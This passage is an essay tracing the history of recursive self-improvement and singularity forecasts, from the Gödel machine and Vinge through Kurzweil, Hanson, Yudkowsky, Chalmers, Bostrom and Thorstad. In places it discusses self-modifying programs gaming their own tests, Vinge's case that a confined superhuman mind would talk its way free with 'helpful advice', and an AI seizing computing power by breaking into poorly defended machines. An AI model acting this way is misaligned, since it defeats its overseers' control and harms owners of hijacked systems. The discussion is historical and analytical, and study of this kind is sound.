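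The design would rule out a trick like H59's. The machine can change its objective only if it proves that the change is better by its *present* objective, so it cannot just award itself a higher score. It would still pursue a badly chosen objective to the end. Schmidhuber notes that if reward came from repeating one simple action forever, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and just repeat the action.

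### Why it stayed on paper

The 2003 paper on the Gödel machine reported no experiments. In his 2020 history, Schmidhuber described experiments with his 1994 system and with a program-search method from 2002, but for the Gödel machine he described only the design and the theorem. There are three main obstacles to building a Gödel machine.

The first obstacle is the time it takes to find proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones exponentially less. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions, and the right program is 20 instructions long and needs a million steps to write its proof. The searcher would need roughly 10^26 steps, or about three years on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second. If the right program were 30 instructions long, the search would take about 30 billion years. The machine can in principle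 speed up its own searcher, but the slow original has to find the first speedup. Schmidhuber ended the paper by asking which useful theorems to add as axioms so that the machine would not have to start from scratch. Automated theorem provers have improved greatly since then, and using one as the starting searcher could reduce this obstacle.

A better prover would still need a correct model of the environment. Schmidhuber answered that the axioms can describe uncertainty, for example by listing a set of possible environments, and that scientists regularly prove theorems about uncertain situations. This works as long as the real environment is in the set and the axioms describe it in enough detail to settle the question. For most questions about learning, the axioms would not be detailed enough. To prove that a new learning rule will make a language model better at answering questions, you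 would need axioms about what people ask and how the answers relate to the training text, and nobody knows how to write those.

Finally, some changes are useful even though nobody can prove it. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, arguing that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes without proof, by trying them and seeing what happens. Lenat had no proof that Eurisko's fleet would win the tournament, for example, but he could look at the results of the battles Eurisko simulated.

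Eurisko could change almost anything about itself, but its scoring was unreliable, so Lenat had to sort the good changes from the bad each morning. The Gödel machine would not need this supervision, but it requires proof that a change is an improvement, which is rarely available outside mathematics. Schmidhuber's 1994 system took a middle course, keeping changes for as long as measured results supported them. Most later self-improving programs also relied on measured results, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with testing. They have the same problem Lenat had with H59, because it may be easier for a program that can rewrite itself to change the test than to get better at the task.

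## 1983 to 2005: futurists name and date the singularity

In 1983, the year after Eurisko's second tournament win, Vernor Vinge gave Good's runaway the name it still has, the singularity. Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, used the term in a short piece in the January issue of *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He argued in it that people would create intelligences greater than their own, and that this would bring a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in doc.surf's encyclopedia article *technological singularity*).

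Vinge had first met the problem when he tried to publish a story about a human of superhuman intelligence. The magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Such a character's ideas can only be as good as the writer's. Vinge came to think that anyone who tried to describe the future in detail faced the same difficulty.

### Vinge's forecast

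He set out the full argument ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, could wake up as a single mind;
- the links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
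- biologists could improve the human brain itself.

The first three depend on better hardware. Hardware had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date on that trend. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results in another thirty, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

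Vinge expected progress to speed up afterwards for much the same reason as Good, and added an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change through the survival or death of the animals that have it. People can imagine the result instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations at far higher speed would be as big a step beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals, and developments once expected in a million years might arrive within a century. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He doubted that governments could prevent it even if all of them wanted to, because any advance in automation brings such an advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

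Vinge also described what to expect if he was wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. People would have a golden age of powerful machines, but progress would end. Hardware in fact kept improving through the early 2000s.

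He was less accurate about the route. He thought that strengthening human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, and that the internet was progressing so quickly that it might bring on the singularity first. The internet has mattered enormously, but mainly as a source of training text for AI, the first item on his list.

### Why a smarter mind is hard to predict

There is a fairly tight argument for the claim that our models fail. If you could always predict a chess engine's next move, you could play the same moves in your own games and be as strong as the engine. You aren't that strong, so you can't always predict its moves. The same reasoning applies to designing a drug or running a company, because anyone who could reliably predict what a better performer would do next could do it too, and would be just as good.

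Guessing nine of every ten of the engine's moves correctly doesn't help much. The chance of foreseeing all 40 of its moves in a game is still only about 1.5%, and after the first wrong guess you are analysing a different game from the one being played. More study doesn't remove the problem, because you lack skill rather than information. If the smarter mind designs a smarter successor, someone who has almost caught up with the first falls behind again.

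You could predict the engine's next move by running a copy of it, but then the copy would be working out the move, not you. To do the same for a superintelligence, you would have to build one first, so this method can't be used to predict what the world will look like before such machines exist.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times our speed, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. People could in principle follow each of its steps, but would always be far behind. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight, and clearly thought not.

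The dog example shows that such gaps exist between species, but not that one exists above us. People can write things down, check one another's work and follow a long proof that they could never have found. A mind whose insights we could follow in this way would surprise us, but we could still understand it. Vinge's strongest conclusions depend on insights that people could not grasp even with an explanation, and he offered only the analogy as evidence that such insights exist.

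### What can still be predicted

Even if nobody can predict a smarter mind's moves, people can often predict the outcome. Under the standard Elo formula, a strong club player rated 1,800 should score about one point in 18,000 games against an engine rated 3,500. Spectators can therefore be almost certain that the engine will win, as they couldn't be in a match between equals, though they can't say which piece will deliver checkmate, or when.

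A forecast like this depends on knowing what the stronger player wants and that it is much more capable than whatever stands in its way. Vinge reasoned this way when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind safely locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, then over years of your time you would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set you free. Vinge didn't know what the advice would be, but his argument doesn't depend on knowing it.

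We could not predict a superintelligence's methods, the technologies it would invent or the order in which it would do things. We could still predict that it would not travel faster than light or get more energy out of a machine than went in, and that it would probably achieve its goals when people opposed them. We could predict something about the resulting world only if we knew those goals. The rules of chess set the players' goals, but an AI's goals depend on how people train it, so how much we could predict depends partly on us.

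Kurzweil, who did most to popularise Vinge's word, never accepted the strong version of the claim. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he thinks we can reason about the singularity just as physicists have learned a lot about black holes without ever having been inside one. He has since sounded more cautious, saying in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that nobody can anticipate what something millions of times more powerful than the brain will do.

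In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay whose argument differs from Vinge's, though the title suggests a return to his. Pachocki argues that modern AI systems are too complicated for anyone to describe fully, because engineers don't write them line by line but grow them by repeating a simple training step an enormous number of times. This would be true even of a system much less clever than its makers, whereas Vinge's argument applies only to a cleverer one, and would apply even if its makers understood every part. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development.

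However, his essay weakens the reply from chess. He reports that AI systems can fail to carry over the values from their training to new situations, and that people can find it hard to be sure how the systems will act. If so, people may know that a system is very good at achieving its goals without knowing what those goals are.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge extrapolated a hardware trend without saying much about why it should continue. Kurzweil offered a reason in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress compounds, and that success attracts money, which speeds up the compounding. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but he expected engineers to switch to a new one and growth to continue.

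Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century, which plots how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend had lasted through four changes of method, from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

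He also made a broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If the 2000s brought progress at twice the rate of the year 2000, the 2010s at four times and so on, the ten decades of this century would add up to 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate, which is the source of his often-quoted figure of 20,000 years. The claim is much harder to test than the chart, because there is no unit for overall progress.

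Growth whose rate grows exponentially is called doubly exponential. A quantity growing this way might rise tenfold in one decade, a hundredfold in the next and ten-thousandfold in the one after that. Such growth is extremely fast but never reaches infinity, a distinction Kurzweil insisted on. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he worked through equations that do reach infinity on a definite date, then set them aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Ord discovered that Kurzweil had said much the same in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

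CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* argues that there is no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to improve infinitely fast. This objection does not apply to Kurzweil, who used "singularity" to describe how the curve of technological progress would look to people who could no longer keep up with it.

### How he got to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two dates come from the same extrapolation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts, goes through the argument for 2045, which needs only a little arithmetic:

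1. Matching the functions of a human brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, would therefore come to 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world will be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. So each year's new computers will provide 10^26, as much as all human brains together.
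3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 by itself. The same spending will then add 10^35 a year, a billion times the capacity of the human race.
4. This is a profound enough change to count as the singularity, so the date is 2045.

Kurzweil expected human-level AI before the singularity because it needs the computing capacity of only one brain. He predicted that this capacity would cost about $1,000 by 2020 and that the necessary software would follow by 2029. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he considered it conservative to expect good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers would then copy the brain's methods.

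AI Impacts noticed that the fourth step is arbitrary. It is unclear why a billion human races' worth of computing should transform the world when one human race's worth, a decade earlier, should not. The argument gives no date for the software, only a claim that it will develop fast. The book is also slightly inconsistent, because the formula in its appendix implies that $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second in 2049, not 2045.

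Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He still defines the singularity as a merger of people with AI, and he expects brains to be linked to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

Kurzweil did lower his estimate of how fast computing power per dollar grows, and the change matters more than he acknowledges. In 2001 and 2005, he had it doubling every year and expected the doubling time to shorten. In 2024, he gave a doubling time of about sixteen months and said that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. The formula in his 2005 appendix implies an increase of about 220,000 times over that period, roughly twenty times the actual gain. On his own data, growth has gone back to being roughly exponential. The upward curve on the logarithmic chart, which was his evidence for faster-than-exponential growth, did not continue.

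If the computing power that $1,000 buys keeps doubling every sixteen months, that sum would buy about 5 × 10^19 calculations per second in 2045. This estimate starts from the formula's value for 2005, applies the 11,200-fold gain and extrapolates from 2023. A trillion dollars a year would then add about 500 times the capacity of all human brains. That may well be enough to transform the world, but Kurzweil derived the 2045 date from a billion-fold addition. His new book keeps the date and speaks of extending our minds "many millions-fold" by then.

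### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's argument that everything accelerates rests partly on lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the computer. The gaps between milestones shrink toward the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had collected thirteen such lists for *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change* (2002) and reached the opposite conclusion from much the same data.

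One difficulty is that people who list milestones know the last century in detail and the Cambrian period hardly at all, so they tend to find many more turning points in the last century. Kurzweil answered that independent lists from different sources agree. This rules out his own bias, but not a bias shared by all the list makers, who lived at the same end of history. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an online discussion of the book, similarly complains that he picked his technological examples and left out those that break the law. Passenger aircraft, for example, fly no faster now than they did in the 1960s.

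Modis also objected that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then bends as it approaches a ceiling. Early on, the two are almost impossible to tell apart. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts out growing at the same rate but has a ceiling of a million, they stand at 1,024 and 1,023 after ten years. After 25 years, the first has passed 33 million, while the second has nearly stopped growing, just below its ceiling. Modis fitted both kinds of curve to his milestones, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the world had already reached the fastest rate of change it would ever see.

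Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but expected a new curve to begin as the old one flattened. He also thought the physical limits to computing were too distant to matter for a long time. This answer is reasonable for computing, where it has held up for more than a century, but, as Solomonoff had admitted, confidence that the next technology will arrive is a matter of faith.

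Neither forecast has held up well. Growth in computing power per dollar is still exponential, and has neither slowed as an S-curve requires nor accelerated as Kurzweil expected. Developments in AI since 2020 also make it hard to believe Modis's claim that the pace of change peaked in the 1990s. He could answer that recent events always seem especially important. Lists of milestones can't settle the question, because people choose which events to include.

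### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain research institute, attacked the software half of Kurzweil's argument. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware would probably keep improving. But they argued that faster hardware running today's programs would not think like a person, and that writing better programs would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human thinking. They said this understanding doesn't grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and specialised knowledge they need to go further. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and concluded that a singularity by 2045 would take breakthroughs nobody could foresee.

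They added that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics, and that such trends can stop. Kurzweil's reply, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), repeats a comparison he had made in 2005. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. In the same way, he argued, single inventions are unpredictable but the overall trend is not. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can explain why the motions of molecules average out, while Kurzweil had only a long run of data and a plausible story.

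He answered that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because its design has to fit into the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Much of the brain must therefore consist of a few patterns repeated many times. The genome does limit how much information the design contains, but the design could still be hard to work out, since a short program can produce behaviour that takes decades to understand.

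Both sides wrongly assumed that scientists had to understand intelligence before engineers could build it. Neuroscience progressed slowly, much as Allen expected, and the whole-brain models that Kurzweil predicted for the mid-2020s don't exist. AI advanced anyway, because researchers trained large neural networks with more and more computing power, without understanding in detail how the resulting networks worked. Pachocki says that OpenAI recognised the importance of scale around 2017, and that events have been in line with Kurzweil's predictions. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil gives a similar explanation, writing that it took decades for computers to become cheap enough to train neural networks. His hardware projections were therefore a better guide to AI progress than his expectation that it would depend on understanding the brain.

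### Nordhaus's economic tests

If machines were about to cause explosive progress, the economy should show early signs of it. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015).

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Suppose a company spends $50 on computing and $50 on everything else, and the price of computing halves. If the company then buys one and a half times as much computing, its computing bill falls to $37.50, and computing's share of its costs drops from 50% to 43%. As this continues, computing becomes a negligible share of spending, and the parts of the economy that improve slowly, such as building houses or caring for patients, hold back growth however capable computers become. If the company instead buys three times as much computing, the bill rises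 to $75 and the share to 60%. The part of the economy that improves fastest then takes up more and more of the total, and growth can accelerate without limit.

Nordhaus tested for signs of an approaching singularity: accelerating productivity, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software within that capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and productivity was not speeding up. A few indicators, including capital's share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take many decades to reach the levels a singularity would imply. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

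These tests are the most careful attempt from this period to check the idea against data. They are good evidence that cheap computing on its own had not started runaway growth by the mid-2010s, but they are less informative about recursive self-improvement. Nordhaus measured the whole economy, and a loop in which AI speeds up AI research could run for some time inside a few companies before it showed up in national statistics. He also had to estimate how well computers replace people using data from decades when they could do only a small part of people's work. That estimate might not hold if machines learned to do most intellectual work, which is the situation Good and Vinge were describing. Even then, the slow parts of the economy could still limit growth, much as manufacturing and testing might hold back Good's machine.

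### The dated predictions in December 2026

Vinge and Kurzweil gave enough dates for a fair check.

| Prediction | Made by | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Supercomputers reach 10^16 calculations per second | Kurzweil, 2005 | About 2010 | True, a year late (Japan's K computer, 2011) |
| Moore's law ends | Kurzweil, 2001 | By 2019 | False; chipmakers still fit more transistors on each chip, though progress has slowed |
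| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain (10^16) | Kurzweil, 2005 | About 2020 | False |
| Cures for most major diseases | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2010s | False |
| Working models of the whole human brain | Kurzweil, 2005 | Mid-2020s | False |
| Desktop machines that build almost any product from cheap materials | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2020s | No sign of them, with three years left |
| A computer passes a demanding Turing test | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | Open |
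| The singularity | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | Open |

According to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, Kurzweil claims that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate. He graded them himself, and his record looks worse in the table's sample. He did best on computer speed and badly wherever progress depended on slow experiments with living tissue or on new ways of building physical things.

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the test, a machine tries to convince judges over text chat that it is human. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winnings go to charity.

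The rules, which Kurzweil set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. Each judge then says who is human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

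When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil rejected the result and said he expected many dubious claims before a real success. Far better systems have since passed tests that are easier than a two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to catch the machine out. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When instructed to play a particular kind of character, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced them that it was the human 73% of the time.

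Forecasters nevertheless expect Kurzweil to win. In October 2025, those on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% probability of yes to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, which Matthew Barnett posted in 2020. An AI could be far more capable than any of the judges and still fail the test, because it has to hide abilities that humans lack. Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that a program that solved every mathematics problem instantly would give itself away.

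## 2001 to 2014: the dispute over speed

Kurzweil expected the whole economy to follow a long, smooth curve to the singularity. Over the same years, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to think that a single program run by one team could go from unimpressive to superintelligent before anyone else had time to respond. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's work in 2001.

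### Seed AI

In *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) used "seed AI" to mean a program designed to understand, modify and improve itself. Programs that improve programs already existed, but their improvements soon stopped. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites other programs so that they run faster without changing what they do. Running one on its own source code produces a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on that source code produces the same compiler again, only sooner, because it applies the same optimisations.

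A seed AI would escape this trap if each improvement made it clever enough to find the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the important thing is whether each one reaches its neighbour. He thought such a program would have several advantages over its makers:

- People can't edit their own neurons, but a program can read and rewrite its own code.
- Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip carries out billions of steps one after another.
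- A program can move to bigger hardware. The front part of our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow sixfold relative to that of other primates. With computing power doubling every eighteen months, a program could have the same increase in under four years, or at once if somebody bought it more machines.
- Programs could pass skills and memories to one another directly, whereas people have to teach each other in words.

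Yudkowsky expected programmers to do nearly all the work of improving a program until it was already quite capable. But he saw no reason for self-improvement to stop at the human level. In his view, humans are just the first species clever enough to build up a culture, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of intelligence lay exactly at their level.

### Reinvested gains

In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he expected AI self-improvement to be fast. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved science, but in each case the thing doing the improving stayed much the same. Today's scientists, for example, have roughly the same brains as the first farmers. He argued that an AI that rewrites itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements.

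Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A £100 bond paying 10% a year earns £300 over thirty years if you spend the interest, and about £1,645 if you reinvest it. Human progress already compounds to some extent, because discoveries lead to other discoveries, and Yudkowsky thought that adding another layer of compounding would have a drastic effect. He expected that improvements would either produce too few further improvements, so that the process died out, or produce more and more of them, so that the AI would "go FOOM". Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

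A reader objected under the post that compound growth has no dividing line between fast and slow. Growth of 1% a year and 1% an hour obey the same equation, so you need an estimate of the rate before you can call either unlikely. Yudkowsky had declined to give one because he thought sudden insights and bottlenecks would make any numerical forecast worthless. The objection is a good one, because his argument shows only that a self-improving system need not follow the old trend, and leaves open how far the system would depart from it.

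Yudkowsky's other route to a jump needs only more computing power, not cleverness. Suppose an AI on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then gains ten thousand times as much computing power, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended computers. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware, so it does more good. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which can start a chain reaction when you add more uranium.

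### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared a blog with Yudkowsky and spent much of late 2008 arguing with him there. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that growth might speed up a great deal, but he doubted that this would happen in one place.

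Hanson pointed out that tools for making better tools are common, and that no company has ever taken over the world with them. Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, came closest to trying. In 1962 he proposed that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968, but he lost most of his funding a few years later and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools never improved the brains of the people using them.

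Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning a good general design for learning, and guessed that about ten more big insights would be enough to build a powerful mind. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning an enormous stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could build a city with a better street layout in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from the people and businesses already in it.

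Yudkowsky's best evidence was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have almost the same parts, and the two lineages separated only about five million years ago, yet humans run the planet. This suggests that a few changes in design can make an enormous difference. Hanson answered that the decisive change was language, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and he saw no reason to expect many more steps of that size. The example doesn't settle the dispute, because a small change in design produced the ability to accumulate knowledge.

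Hanson also identified three sharp accelerations in the growth of human capacities, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He noted that the gains from each spread more widely than those from the last. Humans displaced their closest rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers moving into new land and half through their neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but other countries could copy it, and the first industrial towns depended on trade with other places.

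Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about sixty doublings of capability in a week, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky said this was not quite his view. He expected some years of slow development first, and thought that a jump lasting two years would still support his main conclusions. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

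### How the two views have done

Hanson's 2011 account of progress in AI also describes the following fifteen years well. He wrote that most successes came when computers got cheap enough to use old methods on a larger scale, and that large amounts of data were beating elegant theories. Yudkowsky expected progress to come from a small team with deep insights, working on modest hardware. When someone asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered, "I think emphatically not." The companies that now lead the field use very large neural networks. They are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.

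No single project has left the others behind. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady, and they cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. This seems to fit Hanson's view, in which ideas leak between projects, much better than Yudkowsky's.

Yet Hanson was wrong to call it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He had hopes for Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Large language models are quite close to what he dismissed. They have a fairly simple design and learn from a huge amount of text, and a single model can write software, prove theorems and draft contracts. This fits better with Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence was not a collection of separate skills that different firms would develop piece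 by piece. Yudkowsky also expected an AI to absorb most of its knowledge from the internet, as large language models have. Hanson could fairly reply that humans wrote the text and that the models needed an enormous amount of it.

Hanson also thought that the first human-level machines might be computer copies of scanned human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has since replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress.

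Developments up to 2026 therefore favour Hanson's view of the route to powerful AI, but they don't test Yudkowsky's central prediction. He expected the jump in capability when an AI could do AI theory as well as its builders, and people still direct the research.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers, whose *The Singularity* (2010) gave the argument its most careful form, made no claim about weeks or basements. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

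1. Unless "defeaters" get in the way, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater prevents one of these steps.

In this argument, "before long" could mean centuries, and "soon after" could mean decades. Hanson could accept all of it, because it leaves open whether one team or the whole world economy builds the machines.

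Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to copy what it does. And if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Present AI systems came about in neither way, but their abilities make the premise much easier to accept. The second premise depends on whether engineers can keep improving the method that produces AI.

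The argument depends most on its third premise. Reaching AI++ takes many steps, so the premise relies on the proportionality thesis, which rules out gains that shrink with each step. Chalmers supported the thesis partly by observing that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly modest, but the difference in what they could contribute to designing a thinking machine is huge. This is a reasonable ground for expecting the first step or two to go well. It is much weaker evidence about the twentieth, because by then the machines would be working on problems that no person has ever tried.

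The argument also works only if getting better at AI design makes an AI better at other things. An AI could become very good at making training cheaper without improving at biology or diplomacy, and the self-improvement loop would then not produce a superintelligence.

"Defeaters" are whatever stops people or machines from using an ability they have. Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Examples would be a war that destroyed the chip factories, machines that did not want to build their successors, and a treaty that banned the research. He thought these obstacles were more serious than diminishing returns.

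### Bostrom's relation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, offered a simple way to think about speed:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that people and the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply more than half of the effort.

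Suppose a system has an ability of 1, a team supplies 1 unit of effort a year, and raising the system's ability by 1 takes 10 units. The team alone would add 0.1 a year. If the system also works on itself, with an effort equal to its ability, it at first contributes as much as the team. The result then depends on how recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise ability by 1, changes.

| Who does the work | Effort needed to raise ability by 1 | Ability after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
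|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Always 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| People and the system | Always 10 | 4.4 | 13.8 | 39.2 |
| People and the system | Rises in proportion to ability | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| People and the system | Falls in proportion as ability rises | Infinite after 6.9 years | | |

In the second row, the system does nine tenths of the work by year 16. After that, people contribute little and growth is close to exponential. The system also does most of the work in the third row, but each gain makes the next one harder, and progress is soon hardly faster than in the first row, where people work alone. Passing the crossover is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. In the last row, improvement gets easier as the system gets better, and ability reaches infinity on a definite date, as in Solomonoff's model.

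Bostrom sorted the possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long they would take. A slow one would last decades or centuries, leaving time for new laws and institutions. A moderate one would take months or years, so governments could react but would have to improvise. A fast one would take minutes, hours or days, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on preparations people had already made. He thought the slow case improbable because recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low around the human level. By then the system could have plenty of spare hardware to run on and the whole internet to read. He also expected money and talent to pour in once success looked close. These are good reasons to expect a burst of progress, but they are weak evidence about how long it would last, because the spare hardware and unread text would run out.

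Yudkowsky had tried to make this question more precise a year earlier, in a technical report called *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking you get by using your present thinking to develop faster computers, larger minds or better designs. Suppose an improvement worth 100 units lets an AI find others worth 50, which lead to others worth 25, and so on. The total approaches 200. If each round brings 90% as much as the last, the total approaches 1,000, and if each brings 110%, the total grows without limit. A small change in returns near 100% therefore greatly changes the total.

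Eliezer Yudkowsky looked to the evolution of the human brain, chess programs and the history of computer chips for evidence about the returns on investment in intelligence. He asked both sides to write down their curves for these returns and say which past observations would refute them. He favoured the evidence from evolution, which had produced much greater intelligence from brains only a few times larger. Economists and AI researchers have since begun to estimate such returns from data on AI progress.

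### Thorstad's case against

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, set out the main sceptical arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued first that the hypothesis needs strong evidence, because sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence to far beyond the human level would be extraordinary. He found that Chalmers and Bostrom had given only suggestive reasons for expecting such growth.

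He also had positive reasons for doubt. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping chip density on trend now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But an AI workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs now. At the present rate of efficiency gains, they expect that workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The AI workforce's growth would more than offset the rising difficulty if software ideas get harder to find no faster than chip ideas did. The available estimates for software mostly support an intelligence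 explosion, though they rest on limited data.

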